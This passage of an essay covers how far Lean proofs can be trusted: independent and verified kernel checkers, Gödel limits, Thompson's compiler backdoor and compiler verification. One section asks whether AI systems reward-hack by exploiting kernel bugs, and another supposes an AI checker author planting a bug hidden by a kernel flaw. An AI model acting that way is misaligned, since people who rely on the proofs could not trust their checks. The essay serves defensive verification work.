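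Paulson also suspects that storing proofs leads to complicated rules in the kernel, since the systems that store them seem to be the ones that "put everything into the kernel". The pattern is real, but storage is probably not the cause. LRAT certificates are stored proofs, and their checkers are tiny. Metamath, a proof assistant from the 1990s, stores every proof step, and a complete checker for it takes only a few hundred lines. The complexity in Lean and Rocq comes from a logic with built-in inductive types and computation. Paulson says he is not sure why such logics do not derive these features from something simpler.

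Breitner has since shown that much of this is possible for Lean. In August 2026 he released *lean-inductive-models*, a tool that takes any inductive type in a Lean proof and constructs it from five basic types, with ordinary Lean proofs that the construction obeys the expected rules. The tool catches both exploits of the equality bug. It applies the kind of derivation Paulson recommends to stored proofs.

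His complaint about memory is fair. The exported proofs of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, fill 5.9 gigabytes. But the owner of the file can recheck it whenever a better checker comes out. Someone who had accepted the Collatz disproof could have run the corrected nanoda on the same file and learned that the disproof was invalid. Users can rerun an LCF-style script too, but scripts often stop working when the proof assistant changes, and rerunning one in the same system repeats any mistake still in its kernel.

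De Moura sees another advantage in stored proofs. After the Collatz case, some people suggested restricting Lean's metaprogramming, which lets users write programs that construct definitions and proofs, because the exploit depended on it. De Moura objected that an attacker could bypass any such restriction by writing the compiled file directly. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions on its own, in a separate process, which it can do because the proof is data.

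None of this counts against small kernels. If soundness is the main concern, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, a related system, and this is good advice for a theorem as simple as the payment gate's limit. Someone could rewrite the proof in HOL Light in an hour or two, and the company would then have two proofs in different logics, checked by kernels with no code in common. Rewriting a proof of a million lines would be a huge job, though researchers have built tools that record HOL Light's proofs and translate them for other checkers.

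### Why separate programs make the same mistakes

If two checkers made their mistakes independently, a false proof would rarely get past both. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption for ordinary software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They gave students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs, which Knight and Leveson ran on a million random inputs.

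The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as we would expect from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes on the same parts.

The experiment used student programs and a single problem, so its factor of ten does not apply to proof checkers, but the cause seems to. For example, the official kernel and nanoda both accepted the same false proof in the last bug in the table.

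In late 2026, Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests checkers for Lean, ran 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine accepted the same one, which involved nested inductive types. Some of the six are variants of one another, but they come from four separate projects.

The count of 36 also overstates the number of independent checkers. It includes two versions of the official kernel, as well as *kefir* and *kefir-wasm*, which have the same version number and differ in how they run. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says that lean4lean derives directly from the official C++ code and is "not really an independent implementation".

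Checkers can make the same mistakes even if their developers copied no code. Anyone writing a checker for Lean has to reproduce what the official kernel does, including the parts that are hard to understand. Teams that have the same AI model write their checkers may also get the same errors from it. When choosing a second checker, it is therefore more useful to know who wrote it and what they worked from than how many others are available. Nanoda is a reasonable choice because a different person wrote it in a different language, and its record in 2026 is mostly good.

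If the user requires every checker to accept a proof, adding a checker cannot make an invalid proof more likely to pass, but it does make a valid proof more likely to be rejected. Lean4lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the Arena, but it also rejected seven valid ones, including a formalization of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations. When two checkers disagree, someone has to find out which one is wrong.

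### Have AI systems exploited these bugs on their own?

An AI rewarded whenever a kernel accepts its proof could earn the reward by exploiting a bug in the kernel, which is known as reward hacking. People disagree about whether this has happened with Lean.

In December 2026, Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, "only publicity stunts" in which people made an agent look sneaky. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes a more pessimistic view, that a Lean check is not very informative because Lean may well have more soundness bugs and AIs will reward hack. The post takes a middle position, that a check is informative once somebody has done certain tests.

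The known cases don't settle the matter. According to the release notes, the August discoveries came from adversarial testing, in which people set a model to look for flaws. The Collatz disproof is less clear. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the proof exploited a recently reported bug in nanoda by coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Neither possibility shows what Kumar had asked the model to do.

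Breitner's observation is good evidence that such behaviour is not yet common in public projects. It is weaker evidence about training inside AI companies, which outsiders cannot watch. A recipient does not need to resolve the question, because the same checks protect against a dishonest model and a dishonest supplier, who could cheat by asking a capable model to find these bugs.

### Running the checks

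Lean's developers recommend a program called comparator for proofs that may be malicious. The recipient writes a "challenge" file that states the theorem without a proof, and the supplier provides a "solution" file. A short configuration file, which Reservoir (Lean's package index) shows in its instructions, names the theorems to compare and the axioms that the proof may use. Comparator then does the following:

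1. It builds the supplier's solution inside a sandbox, so that the supplier's code cannot tamper with the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the finished proof as data.
3. It confirms that the solution proves the theorem in the challenge and uses only the permitted axioms.
4. It has the official kernel check the exported proof, and then nanoda if the recipient has enabled it.

The sandbox is necessary because a Lean proof can run arbitrary code while it is being built. The Lean Language Reference warns that a determined attacker's library can compromise the whole system this way, making any further checks meaningless.

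The configuration in the instructions has nanoda switched off. Anyone who copied it would have had no protection against the Collatz bug, which affected comparator's users, until the developers fixed the kernel. The public web version now runs nanoda by default, and after the Collatz case the developers began updating its copy of nanoda daily.

De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) announces that Lean 4.35.0 includes the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean and two verified checkers, con-leche and con-ron. De Moura asks users to report any proof on which the kernels disagree.

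The Lean Kernel Arena helps with choosing and maintaining these programs. It has grown quickly. *Kernel Arena Update* (Breitner, 2026) listed five checkers in February, only three of them complete. The arena's tests now include the Collatz exploit, so a new checker that repeats the mistake will fail publicly. A checker with a perfect score avoids the errors that people have thought to test for, but it may still have others.

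The second check takes little time for a project of ordinary size. The official kernel takes 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, nanoda takes 16, and the fastest checker takes about a minute. The Arena calculates these times from the number of instructions.

### Proofs of millions of lines

AI has made formal proofs much longer. Hales (2026) compares two of them in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. His own proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, has about 500,000 lines and took around 20 years of human work. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced in September 2026 has 13 million lines, which its AI wrote in 11 days.

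Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, to look at the Fermat proof. His computer quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile it, and he told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. It compiled on a machine Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few people have such a machine, so a very long proof may get far fewer independent checks than a short one.

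Buzzard's difficulty was with compiling, which reruns the code that builds the proof. A separate checker only has to read the result, but this also becomes awkward at large sizes. If time and file size grew in proportion to line count from Mathlib's 2.5 million lines, nanoda would need about an hour and a half to check the 13 million lines of Fermat, and the exported file would be roughly 31 gigabytes. De Moura mentions proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. At the same rate, checking one would take more than four days and require a file of about 2.4 terabytes. These estimates are crude, since some lines take far longer to check than others, but they suggest that storage and memory will cause trouble sooner than processor time.

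De Moura agrees that the current method of external checking does not scale to the largest projects. His developers are working on a more compact export format and on incremental checking, in which a checker examines only what has changed since the last run. With incremental checking, users must also trust the record of what has already passed. After every soundness fix, they would have to discard that record and recheck everything, because an older version of the checker may have accepted something false.

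Suppliers can help by shortening their proofs. Hales reports that the company Math Inc. produced about 500,000 lines for a theorem on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, later pruned to about 200,000. A company that pays for a safety proof could ask for similar pruning, and could require that two unrelated checkers accept the shortened proof on a computer the company can afford.

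## Proving the checker itself correct

Two checkers can share a mistake, as the official Lean kernel and nanoda did in 2026. A verified checker comes with a machine-checked proof that its code has no such mistakes. But some program has to check that proof too, so the regress seems to start again. How much assurance the proof gives depends on what it proves, what it assumes and which program checked it.

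### What the theorem states

A correctness theorem for a checker $C$ can be an implementation theorem or a soundness theorem. An implementation theorem states that every file $C$ accepts is a proof in a theory $T$. It rules out programming mistakes, such as forgetting to check the type of an argument, but does not show that $T$ is consistent.

A soundness theorem states that everything $C$ accepts is true in a model, a mathematical structure that gives each expression of the theory a meaning. The usual model of Lean's theory consists of sets. Each type stands for a set, and each expression of that type stands for a member of the set. A proposition stands for a set with one member if it is true, and for the empty set if it is false. Write $[e]$ for what the expression $e$ stands for. If $C$ accepts $p$ as a proof of $A$, the theorem guarantees that

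$$[p] \in [A]$$

Lean's proposition "False" stands for the empty set, so $C$ cannot accept a proof of it. For the payment gate, $A$ states that the total never exceeds 200 dollars. If $C$ accepts a proof of $A$, then $[A]$ has a member, so $A$ is true in the model.

Both kinds of theorem have gaps. They usually concern the checker's source code, which a compiler could mistranslate. If they start from the parsed proof, the parser must also be trusted. They also allow the checker to reject valid proofs, so even a program that rejects every file satisfies both.

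### Living with Gödel's second theorem

If the checker $C$ accepts every proof in the theory $T$, then a soundness theorem for $C$ implies that $T$ is consistent, which $T$ cannot prove if it is consistent. People who verify checkers have therefore proved only an implementation theorem, proved the soundness of a weaker theory than the one they work in, or assumed something that $T$ cannot prove.

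Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) need such an assumption to reason about higher-order logic (HOL), the logic of HOL Light and HOL4, inside HOL itself. They assume that a "large enough" type exists, and they try to make this mean the same as the well-known set-theoretic assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists.

An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets, either by forming the set of all subsets of a set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. The sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, the standard set theory, so if one exists, ZFC is consistent. Set theorists have worked with such cardinals since the 1930s without finding a contradiction. Some mathematicians would still rather not assume they exist, but other doubts about a safety proof are probably more pressing.

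### HOL Light, Milawa and Candle

In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison (2006) used HOL Light to study its own kernel. He wrote a detailed but imperfect model of the kernel's core as a set of mathematical definitions, and proved it sound. HOL Light cannot prove its full logic consistent, but it can do so for the logic without the axiom of infinity, because every type can then be finite and the full logic can easily construct a universe of finite sets. To cover the full logic, Harrison added an axiom that provides a larger universe.

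Harrison wrote the model by hand and left out the rules for making definitions, so the theorem was not about the OCaml program that people run. He did not think this was urgent, and his conference slides described a "robust view" that a bug in a theorem prover will rarely make it seem to have proved a genuine mathematical result, and that errors in the specification are a more likely problem. That view was reasonable when nobody was trying to get a false proof past the kernel, but in 2026 a bug did make a prover seem to have disproved the Collatz conjecture.

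Jared Davis took a different approach in 2009 with Milawa, a theorem prover that starts from a short, simple proof checker, A. He used A to check a proof that a somewhat more powerful checker, B, accepts only formulas that A could also prove. He then used B to check a similar proof about C, and so on up to a full theorem prover that searches for proofs automatically.

Suppose B can go from "P", "if P then Q" and "if Q then R" straight to R, whereas A needs two steps. To justify the shortcut, one proves that replacing each use of it with the two steps turns any B-proof into an A-proof. Gödel's theorem does not rule out such a proof, because it does not show that A's logic is consistent. Unlike in the regress of verifiers, each checker is simpler than the one it helps to verify, and the chain ends at a program short enough to read.

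For some years, the only evidence that Milawa's kernel, A, was correct was that people had read it. In *The Reflective Milawa Theorem Prover is Sound*, Davis and Myreen used HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel, 1,700 lines of Lisp, implements it faithfully. They then combined this result with a verified Lisp runtime they had already written, about 7,500 lines of machine code. Their final theorem is that Milawa never reports a false statement as proved when it runs on this runtime. The proof needs no extra axiom because HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's.

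Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues completed in 2022, does something similar for HOL Light. It is a copy of HOL Light in CakeML, a version of ML with a verified compiler. Its correctness theorem, also proved in HOL4, is that every fact the machine code outputs is valid in higher-order logic. The theorem fills both gaps in Harrison's work, because it applies to the program itself and covers definitions, to which Ramana Kumar and colleagues had already extended Harrison's soundness proof. Because HOL4 and Candle have essentially the same logic, the soundness proof has to assume that there are enough sets to build a model of that logic.

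### Type checkers for Rocq and Lean

Verifying a kernel for Rocq or Lean is harder because their logics have built-in computation and inductive types. MetaRocq (formerly MetaCoq) is a type checker for Rocq, written and verified in Rocq. Its main result is an implementation theorem. The project also proves that the checker is complete, meaning that it does not wrongly reject anything in the part of the language it covers.

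Gödel's theorem can limit even a proof that a checker's implementation is correct. Rocq's checker compares expressions by computing them, so proving that it always finishes requires knowing that every such computation ends. This would imply that Rocq's logic is consistent, which Rocq cannot prove unless it is inconsistent, so MetaRocq assumes as an axiom that these computations end. It also assumes that the guard checker, which tests whether recursive definitions terminate, is correct. Carneiro writes in *Lean4Lean* that the guard checker has been a source of soundness bugs, and that MetaRocq could not yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacked two features the library uses.

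Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, a checker for Lean written in Lean, avoids the question of termination by limiting the depth of nested calls. At the limit, it stops without accepting the proof, so the limit cannot make it unsound. The checker needs some limit anyway, because certain expressions in Lean's logic compute forever. A depth of 1,000 was enough to check all of Mathlib. The check took lean4lean about 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official kernel.

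Carneiro wrote a complete checker first and has been verifying it piece by piece. His paper proves that the four central functions obey Lean's rules, given a fixed collection of earlier definitions. The proof does not cover inductive types or the function that adds new definitions, and without that function nobody can use the kernel. In October 2026, de Moura expected the verification to be complete within a few months. In December, Breitner passed on a rumour that an AI had finished the missing theory, though nobody had published it.

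The unfinished proof has already exposed a soundness bug in Lean. Every expression carries a small number that records whether it contains variables referring to something outside it. In a very deeply nested expression, this number could overflow. The code detected the overflow but printed an error message and continued with the value 0, which means "no outside variables". Carneiro found the bug because he could not prove that a function using this number was correct. Working backwards, he constructed an expression nested about 17 million levels deep, which ordinary tests would be unlikely to include. With it he made Lean treat two different universes of types as equal, which leads to a contradiction.

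Lean's developers changed the code so that the program crashes instead of continuing. But Lean's logic does not model crashes, so Carneiro's proof still relied on what he calls an unsound assumption about the field. Anyone who receives a correctness proof for a checker should therefore ask for the list of axioms it uses, just as they would for a safety proof.

Carneiro also found a mistake in his own 2019 thesis on Lean's type theory. The proof that every expression has essentially only one type depends on a faulty lemma, and he now lists the result as a conjecture. The mistake does not affect his argument that Lean is consistent, which can be made without the lemma. But it went unnoticed for several years in a document that specialists relied on, which is a good reason to have a computer check this kind of mathematics.

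### con-leche and con-ron

The kernel bugs of 2026 made finishing a verified checker more urgent. On 30 July, Joachim Breitner asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write a slightly different kind, a *verifying* checker, which would justify each step as it ran. If it simplified $e$ to $e'$, it would also construct a proof in a small set theory that $[e]=[e']$, and if it found that $e$ had type $t$, it would construct a proof that $[e]\in[t]$. The checker itself would not need to be proved correct, because every run would produce proofs of its own results.

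After a few weeks, the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow. The set-theoretic statements were large, and the program had to repeat work to prove them. For example, before applying a function to an argument, it had to confirm again that the argument belonged to the function's domain. Breitner calls this extra work the "certification tax". He abandoned the program and turned to a verified checker, which avoids the extra work because one proof covers every run in advance.

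The result was con-leche, which de Moura describes as the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and has a consistency proof. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's "heavy supervision". The theorem states that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, where an environment is the collection of axioms, definitions and theorems that a checker has accepted so far. The model follows Carneiro's, and the proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

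Verification has not made con-leche slow. When checking Mathlib, it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads. It does need maintenance, because Lean's developers are simplifying the kernel's logic. Each time they change it, Breitner has to make the same change in con-leche and repair the proof, which covers only the version it was written for.

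The theorem is about con-leche's source code, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the running program accept a false proof. The runtime includes the library for arithmetic on very large numbers, which checkers use heavily. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, producing con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura argues that the same bug is very unlikely to occur in both languages' compilers or runtimes, so a proof that passes both checkers is well protected against such bugs. But the two programs share an algorithm, so con-ron adds little protection if the theorem about con-leche is wrong. The claim that con-ron is correct also depends on trusting Aeneas.

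### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines. Mathematicians and Lean's developers began checking it the same day, and Sutherland (2026) logged the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

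Lean's official kernel accepted all 175,187 modules of the library in the early evening, Universal Time. Nanoda accepted the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, after 28 minutes on 80 threads. The current development version of con-leche accepted the same file in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, checking 1,468,418 declarations. Lean4lean accepted every module, but five first hit its step limit and passed only after Sutherland raised the limit.

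The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined to give a verdict because they did not support one kind of inductive type in the proof. Sutherland notes that this is not a rejection. Declining is a sensible way for a verified checker to handle a feature its theorem does not cover, but a user may have to wait for a newer version.

Con-leche also has a mode that compares two files. It compared Alpöge's proof with a file that stated the theorems without proofs and depended only on Mathlib. Con-leche confirmed that the proof establishes all five of its main theorems exactly as stated, including the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib's wording.

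The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced "full confidence" in the proof. By then, con-ron was listed among the checkers that had accepted it. The statement gives the two verified checkers a special role because they have been proved, "relative to set theory", to be unable to accept a false proof. It adds that this addresses the concern that Lean's logic itself might be flawed.

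The verdicts of the official kernel and nanoda were already good evidence. But both had accepted the Collatz disproof in July, and the Riemann proof was far too long for anyone to search by eye for a similar trick. If the theorem about con-leche holds, no trick that exploits a programming mistake can work on it, including tricks nobody has thought of.

### Lean's logic and set theory

The phrase "relative to set theory" refers to results that connect Lean's logic to ZFC. In 1997, Benjamin Werner showed that a type theory like Lean's can model ZFC, and that ZFC with inaccessible cardinals can model such a type theory. Hales thinks this should reassure mathematicians who are used to set theory. Carneiro's 2019 thesis built a model of Lean's own theory, assuming infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. The model uses larger and larger inaccessible cardinals to interpret Lean's infinite series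 of type universes, each of which contains the one before.

Let ZFC∞ be ZFC plus the assumption that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Werner's and Carneiro's results together show that Lean's theory and ZFC∞ are equiconsistent, meaning that if either is consistent, so is the other. Equiconsistency alone gives little reason to believe what a theory proves. Bresolin and Mamino point out in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that ZFC is also equiconsistent with ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", yet few people would believe a statement because the second theory proves it.

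They imagine a mathematician who accepts ZFC∞ and receives a Lean proof that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2). Knowing that Lean's theory is consistent would not be enough to conclude that this statement is true, because the statement claims that beyond every number there is another pair, and so it is not Π1.

Bresolin and Mamino prove that the mathematician can nevertheless believe it. For every statement in the language of second-order arithmetic, which can talk about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, Lean proves the statement if and only if ZFC∞ does. Rute and Olšák (2025) had sketched a similar argument for statements about numbers in an online discussion:

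1. Suppose Lean proves a statement $\varphi$ about the natural numbers.
2. ZFC∞ can construct a model of Lean's theory, so it can prove that $\varphi$ is true of the natural numbers in that model.
3. Those natural numbers have the same structure as the ordinary ones in set theory, so ZFC∞ proves $\varphi$ itself.

The other direction works the same way, with a model of set theory inside Lean.

The theorem covers any claim about what a program does, so it applies to "the gate eventually answers every request" as well as to the 200-dollar limit. Someone who accepts what ZFC∞ proves about numbers can accept a Lean proof of either.

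Bresolin and Mamino have had Lean check only the direction from set theory to Lean. They prove the opposite direction, which is the one a buyer needs, on paper using Carneiro's model. Carneiro says his 2019 soundness proof does not apply directly to Lean 4, because Lean 4 added nested inductive types and a rule about structures that affect the theory. The proof about con-leche helps here because it covers whatever con-leche accepts, and con-leche can check all of Mathlib.

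### Is the argument circular?

Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. If that kernel is faulty, it might have accepted a false proof, and con-leche would then seem no more trustworthy than the kernel. To judge this objection, suppose a company runs con-leche on a false safety proof, and consider what has to go wrong for con-leche to accept it.

Leaving aside problems with compilers or set theory, con-leche can accept an invalid proof only if it has a bug. Its correctness theorem would then be false, so the official kernel must have accepted an invalid proof of that theorem. Both programs would therefore have to fail, each on a different file.

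Their faults also have to fit together. An honest attempt to prove con-leche correct would get stuck at the buggy code, as Carneiro's did at the overflow, unless the kernel's bug let the proof continue at exactly that point. Most of the kernel bugs of 2026 needed input carefully constructed to exploit them, so it would be a remarkable accident for one to occur there. The table shows what happens in each case.

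| Fault | Effect on a company that relies on con-leche |
|---|---|
| A bug in con-leche only | The correctness theorem is false, and the kernel accepts no proof of it, so the author finds the bug. |
| A bug in the official kernel only | The kernel might accept an invalid proof about con-leche, but con-leche is correct anyway and rejects false safety proofs. |
| Bugs in both, where the kernel's bug hides con-leche's | Con-leche can accept a false safety proof. |
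| A mistake in the statement of the correctness theorem | Con-leche may have a bug that the theorem does not rule out. |
| A contradiction in the set theory that the theorem assumes | The theorem gives no assurance. |
| A fault in the compiler, runtime or processor | Con-leche may accept a false proof even though its source code is correct. |

A checker is much less trustworthy when the only evidence that it is correct is its own approval. For example, a single bug that makes it accept every file above a certain size could lead it to accept both a long false proof of its own correctness and a long false safety proof.

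The need for two matching faults is less reassuring if the author is dishonest. Whoever writes both a checker and its correctness proof could plant a bug in the checker and use a kernel bug to hide it. Claude wrote both for con-leche, though there is no sign that it did this. A company can guard against this by checking the correctness proof with other programs, such as nanoda, and rechecking it whenever someone fixes a kernel bug. It can also require the official kernel to accept the safety proof itself, so that a false safety proof would have to exploit a bug in the kernel as well as the one in con-leche.

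None of these precautions fully rules out an inconsistency in Lean's logic. If that logic were inconsistent, Lean could prove con-leche correct whether or not it was, and a perfect kernel would accept the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore go a little too far in suggesting that the verified checkers deal with this concern. Still, someone writing a proof in good faith would be unlikely to use the contradiction by accident. Werner and Carneiro also argued for the logic's consistency outside Lean, using ordinary mathematics on paper.

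A correctness proof in a different logic would be better evidence on this point. Milawa already has one, in HOL4. For Lean, Bresolin and Mamino suggest formalizing Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle for set theory. They expect this to take substantial work, but it would produce a Lean kernel whose correctness proof does not depend on Lean. It could also let people translate Lean proofs about numbers into set theory and check them there.

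## Trusting the compiler, the runtime and the hardware

Con-leche's correctness theorem covers its source code, but a processor runs the machine code that a compiler produces from that source. The program also depends on a physical chip and on a runtime, a library that handles jobs such as allocating memory. A fault in the compiler, the runtime or the chip could make a checker or payment gate fail even if its source code is correct.

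### Thompson's compiler

A compiler is also a program, and it is often compiled by an earlier version of itself. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how he had used this to hide an attack in the Unix C compiler.

1. He added code to the compiler's source that recognised the Unix login program. Whenever the compiler translated that program, it inserted a back door, so that login also accepted a password Thompson knew.
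2. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this. He therefore added more code, which recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both additions into the translated version.
3. He compiled the altered source and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He deleted both additions from the source.

The source is now clean, but anyone who compiles it with the installed compiler gets a new compiler with both additions. Reading the source cannot reveal the attack, because the attack exists only in machine code.

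The same trick would work on a proof checker. A corrupted compiler could recognise the checker's source and make the compiled version accept any file containing a secret phrase. A theorem about the source would still be true, but the company would be running a different program.

Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode could hide the attack just as well. Almost nobody could write all of this code themselves, but there are ways to test a compiler that somebody else built.

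### Compiling the compiler twice

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) developed one such test from an idea Henry Spencer posted in 1998. Suppose a company has a compiler $A$ in machine code and the source code $s$ that $A$ was supposedly compiled from. The company also needs a second compiler $T$ that can compile $s$, preferably one that other people wrote.

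| Step | Compiler used | Source compiled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $A$ | $s$ | Should be identical to $A$ |
| 2 | $T$ | $s$ | A new compiler, $B_1$ |
| 3 | $B_1$ | $s$ | Another new compiler, $B_2$ |

The company then compares $B_2$ with $A$ bit by bit. Step 1 confirms only that the build is repeatable, and a corrupted compiler would pass that check too.

$B_1$ should behave as $s$ describes, though its bytes will normally differ from those of $A$ because $T$ translates in its own way. Similarly, two C compilers produce different machine code for a program that prints the sum 2 + 2, but both versions print 4. So $B_2$ is the result of compiling $s$ with a compiler that behaves as $s$ describes. If $A$ has no hidden code, it was made that way too, and the two files are identical. Any hidden code in $A$ will be missing from $B_2$, because $A$ played no part in steps 2 and 3.

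The company no longer has to assume that $A$ is uncorrupted, but it does have to assume that $T$ does not contain hidden code that recognises $s$ and inserts the same attack. $T$ can be slow or old, and can have back doors aimed at other programs. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers, and the company can repeat the test with a third. The test also requires that $s$ always produces the same output from the same input, and that the computer running the test is not corrupted.

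Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs share mistakes is less of a problem here. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), argues that two teams are extremely unlikely to write the same self-copying attack by accident. Wheeler tried the test on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, and it detected the corruption.

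A match shows only that $A$ corresponds to the source $s$, so someone still has to read $s$ to look for attacks. A mismatch may have a harmless cause, such as a date stamp in the file.

### Starting from 357 bytes

Developers can also avoid inheriting a compiler at all. Linux distributions usually begin with a set of ready-made programs that their developers take on trust. For Guix, one such distribution, these programs totaled about 250 megabytes, which is nearly impossible to inspect.

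Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) describes a build that starts from hex0, a 357-byte program that reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file and writes the corresponding bytes. For example, it turns the digits "58" into the byte for a particular processor instruction. The source of hex0 is itself a list of such digits with comments, so a person can compare it with the program byte by byte.

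Hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, and after several steps this produces a compiler for a simple form of C. That compiler builds a larger one called Mes, which builds TinyCC. TinyCC leads to an old version of GCC and then a newer one. More than 22,000 software packages depend on this sequence.

In 2023, the build still needed a precompiled program of about 25 megabytes to run the first steps, and it ran on an existing Linux kernel. An attack could hide in either, and someone must also read the source code at every step. Still, a compiler built this way would be a good choice for $T$ in Wheeler's test, because it does not descend from the compiler under suspicion.

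### Compilers with a correctness proof

Neither method deals with accidental bugs in a compiler's source. In 2011, researchers reported using random test programs to find 325 bugs across eleven C compilers, with bugs in every one. The eleven included CompCert, the best-known verified C compiler. Its theorem guarantees that the assembly code (machine instructions in readable form) behaves as the source does if compilation succeeds and the program avoids undefined behaviour, such as reading past the end of an array.

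The random tests nevertheless made CompCert produce wrong code. One test checked whether −1 is at most a value that could only be 0 or 1, and the compiled program gave the result false. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which prepares the source for the verified stages and had not itself been verified at the time. The testers found no wrong-code bugs in the verified optimisation stages, although they found such bugs in every other compiler they tested. They then tested a newer version, in which more of the front end was verified, for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code.

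The tests also exposed a problem in CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model did not limit the size of a number in certain instructions, so CompCert could produce an instruction that does not exist. The assembler, which turns assembly code into bytes, rejected it.

Later bugs were also outside the proof. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes one in the unverified code that expands "copy this block of memory" into individual instructions. The bug could produce wrong code without warning on four processor families. The trusted base also includes the tool that translates CompCert itself from Rocq into OCaml, and the ordinary OCaml compiler that then compiles it.

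Engineers can shrink this unverified part. Framatome uses CompCert for software that shuts down nuclear reactors safely. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a new expansion that they wrote to speed up memory copying and proved correct. Framatome's engineers specify the control logic as diagrams, which another program converts to C. Before CompCert compiles the C, a separately written verifier that shares no code with that program checks that the C has exactly the blocks and connections in the diagram and runs the blocks in a permitted order.

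Most projects still use an ordinary compiler, sometimes for practical reasons. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents a verification tool that relies on the C compiler Clang being correct. Its developers had tried CompCert, but at the time it did not support many of their users' processors.

CakeML avoids CompCert's dependence on OCaml. Its compiler is a function defined in the logic of the proof assistant HOL4, and HOL4 can calculate the function's result by proof. According to Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, this produces a theorem of the form

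$$\mathit{compile}(\mathit{program}) = \mathit{bytes}$$

where both the program and the list of bytes are written out in full. A general theorem states that the compiler preserves behaviour. Together they show that *these bytes* behave as the program does, so the final theorem need not mention the compiler.

The developers also applied the CakeML compiler to itself and obtained machine code for it, with a proof that the code implements the compiler correctly. It is not obvious how Thompson's attack could work here, because no ordinary compiler produced the code. An attacker would have to make HOL4 accept a false theorem.

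HOL4, however, runs on an ordinary ML compiler. *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out that CakeML, which was verified in HOL4, could not run HOL4. Even if it could, we would still need to trust HOL4, because a faulty prover might approve itself, as *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) explains.

The one exception to CakeML's theorem is that the compiled program may stop early if it runs out of memory. This is harmless for a checker, which would stop without accepting the proof, and for a gate that approves nothing after it stops.

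### Faults in Lean's runtime

Lean's compiler and runtime have no such proof, and two discoveries in 2026 show what can go wrong. The first concerns lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test in which a Claude agent fuzzed lean-zip, running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to try to make it fail. The agent was not told that the code was verified. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

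One was in the Lean runtime. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24+n$ bytes of memory, with the sum calculated in 64 bits. A 156-byte file could claim to contain $2^{64}-1$ bytes of data, in which case the runtime calculated

$$24 + (2^{64}-1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The Lean runtime reserved about 23 bytes but let the program read far more than that into them, overwriting whatever was stored next to them. This bug affected every version of Lean up to that time, and therefore potentially every program compiled with it. The eight-bit payment gate had the same kind of bug, which made its total of 300 wrap round to 44.

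The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no theorems. A tiny file with an enormous stated data size made the program try to allocate more memory than the computer had, and crash.

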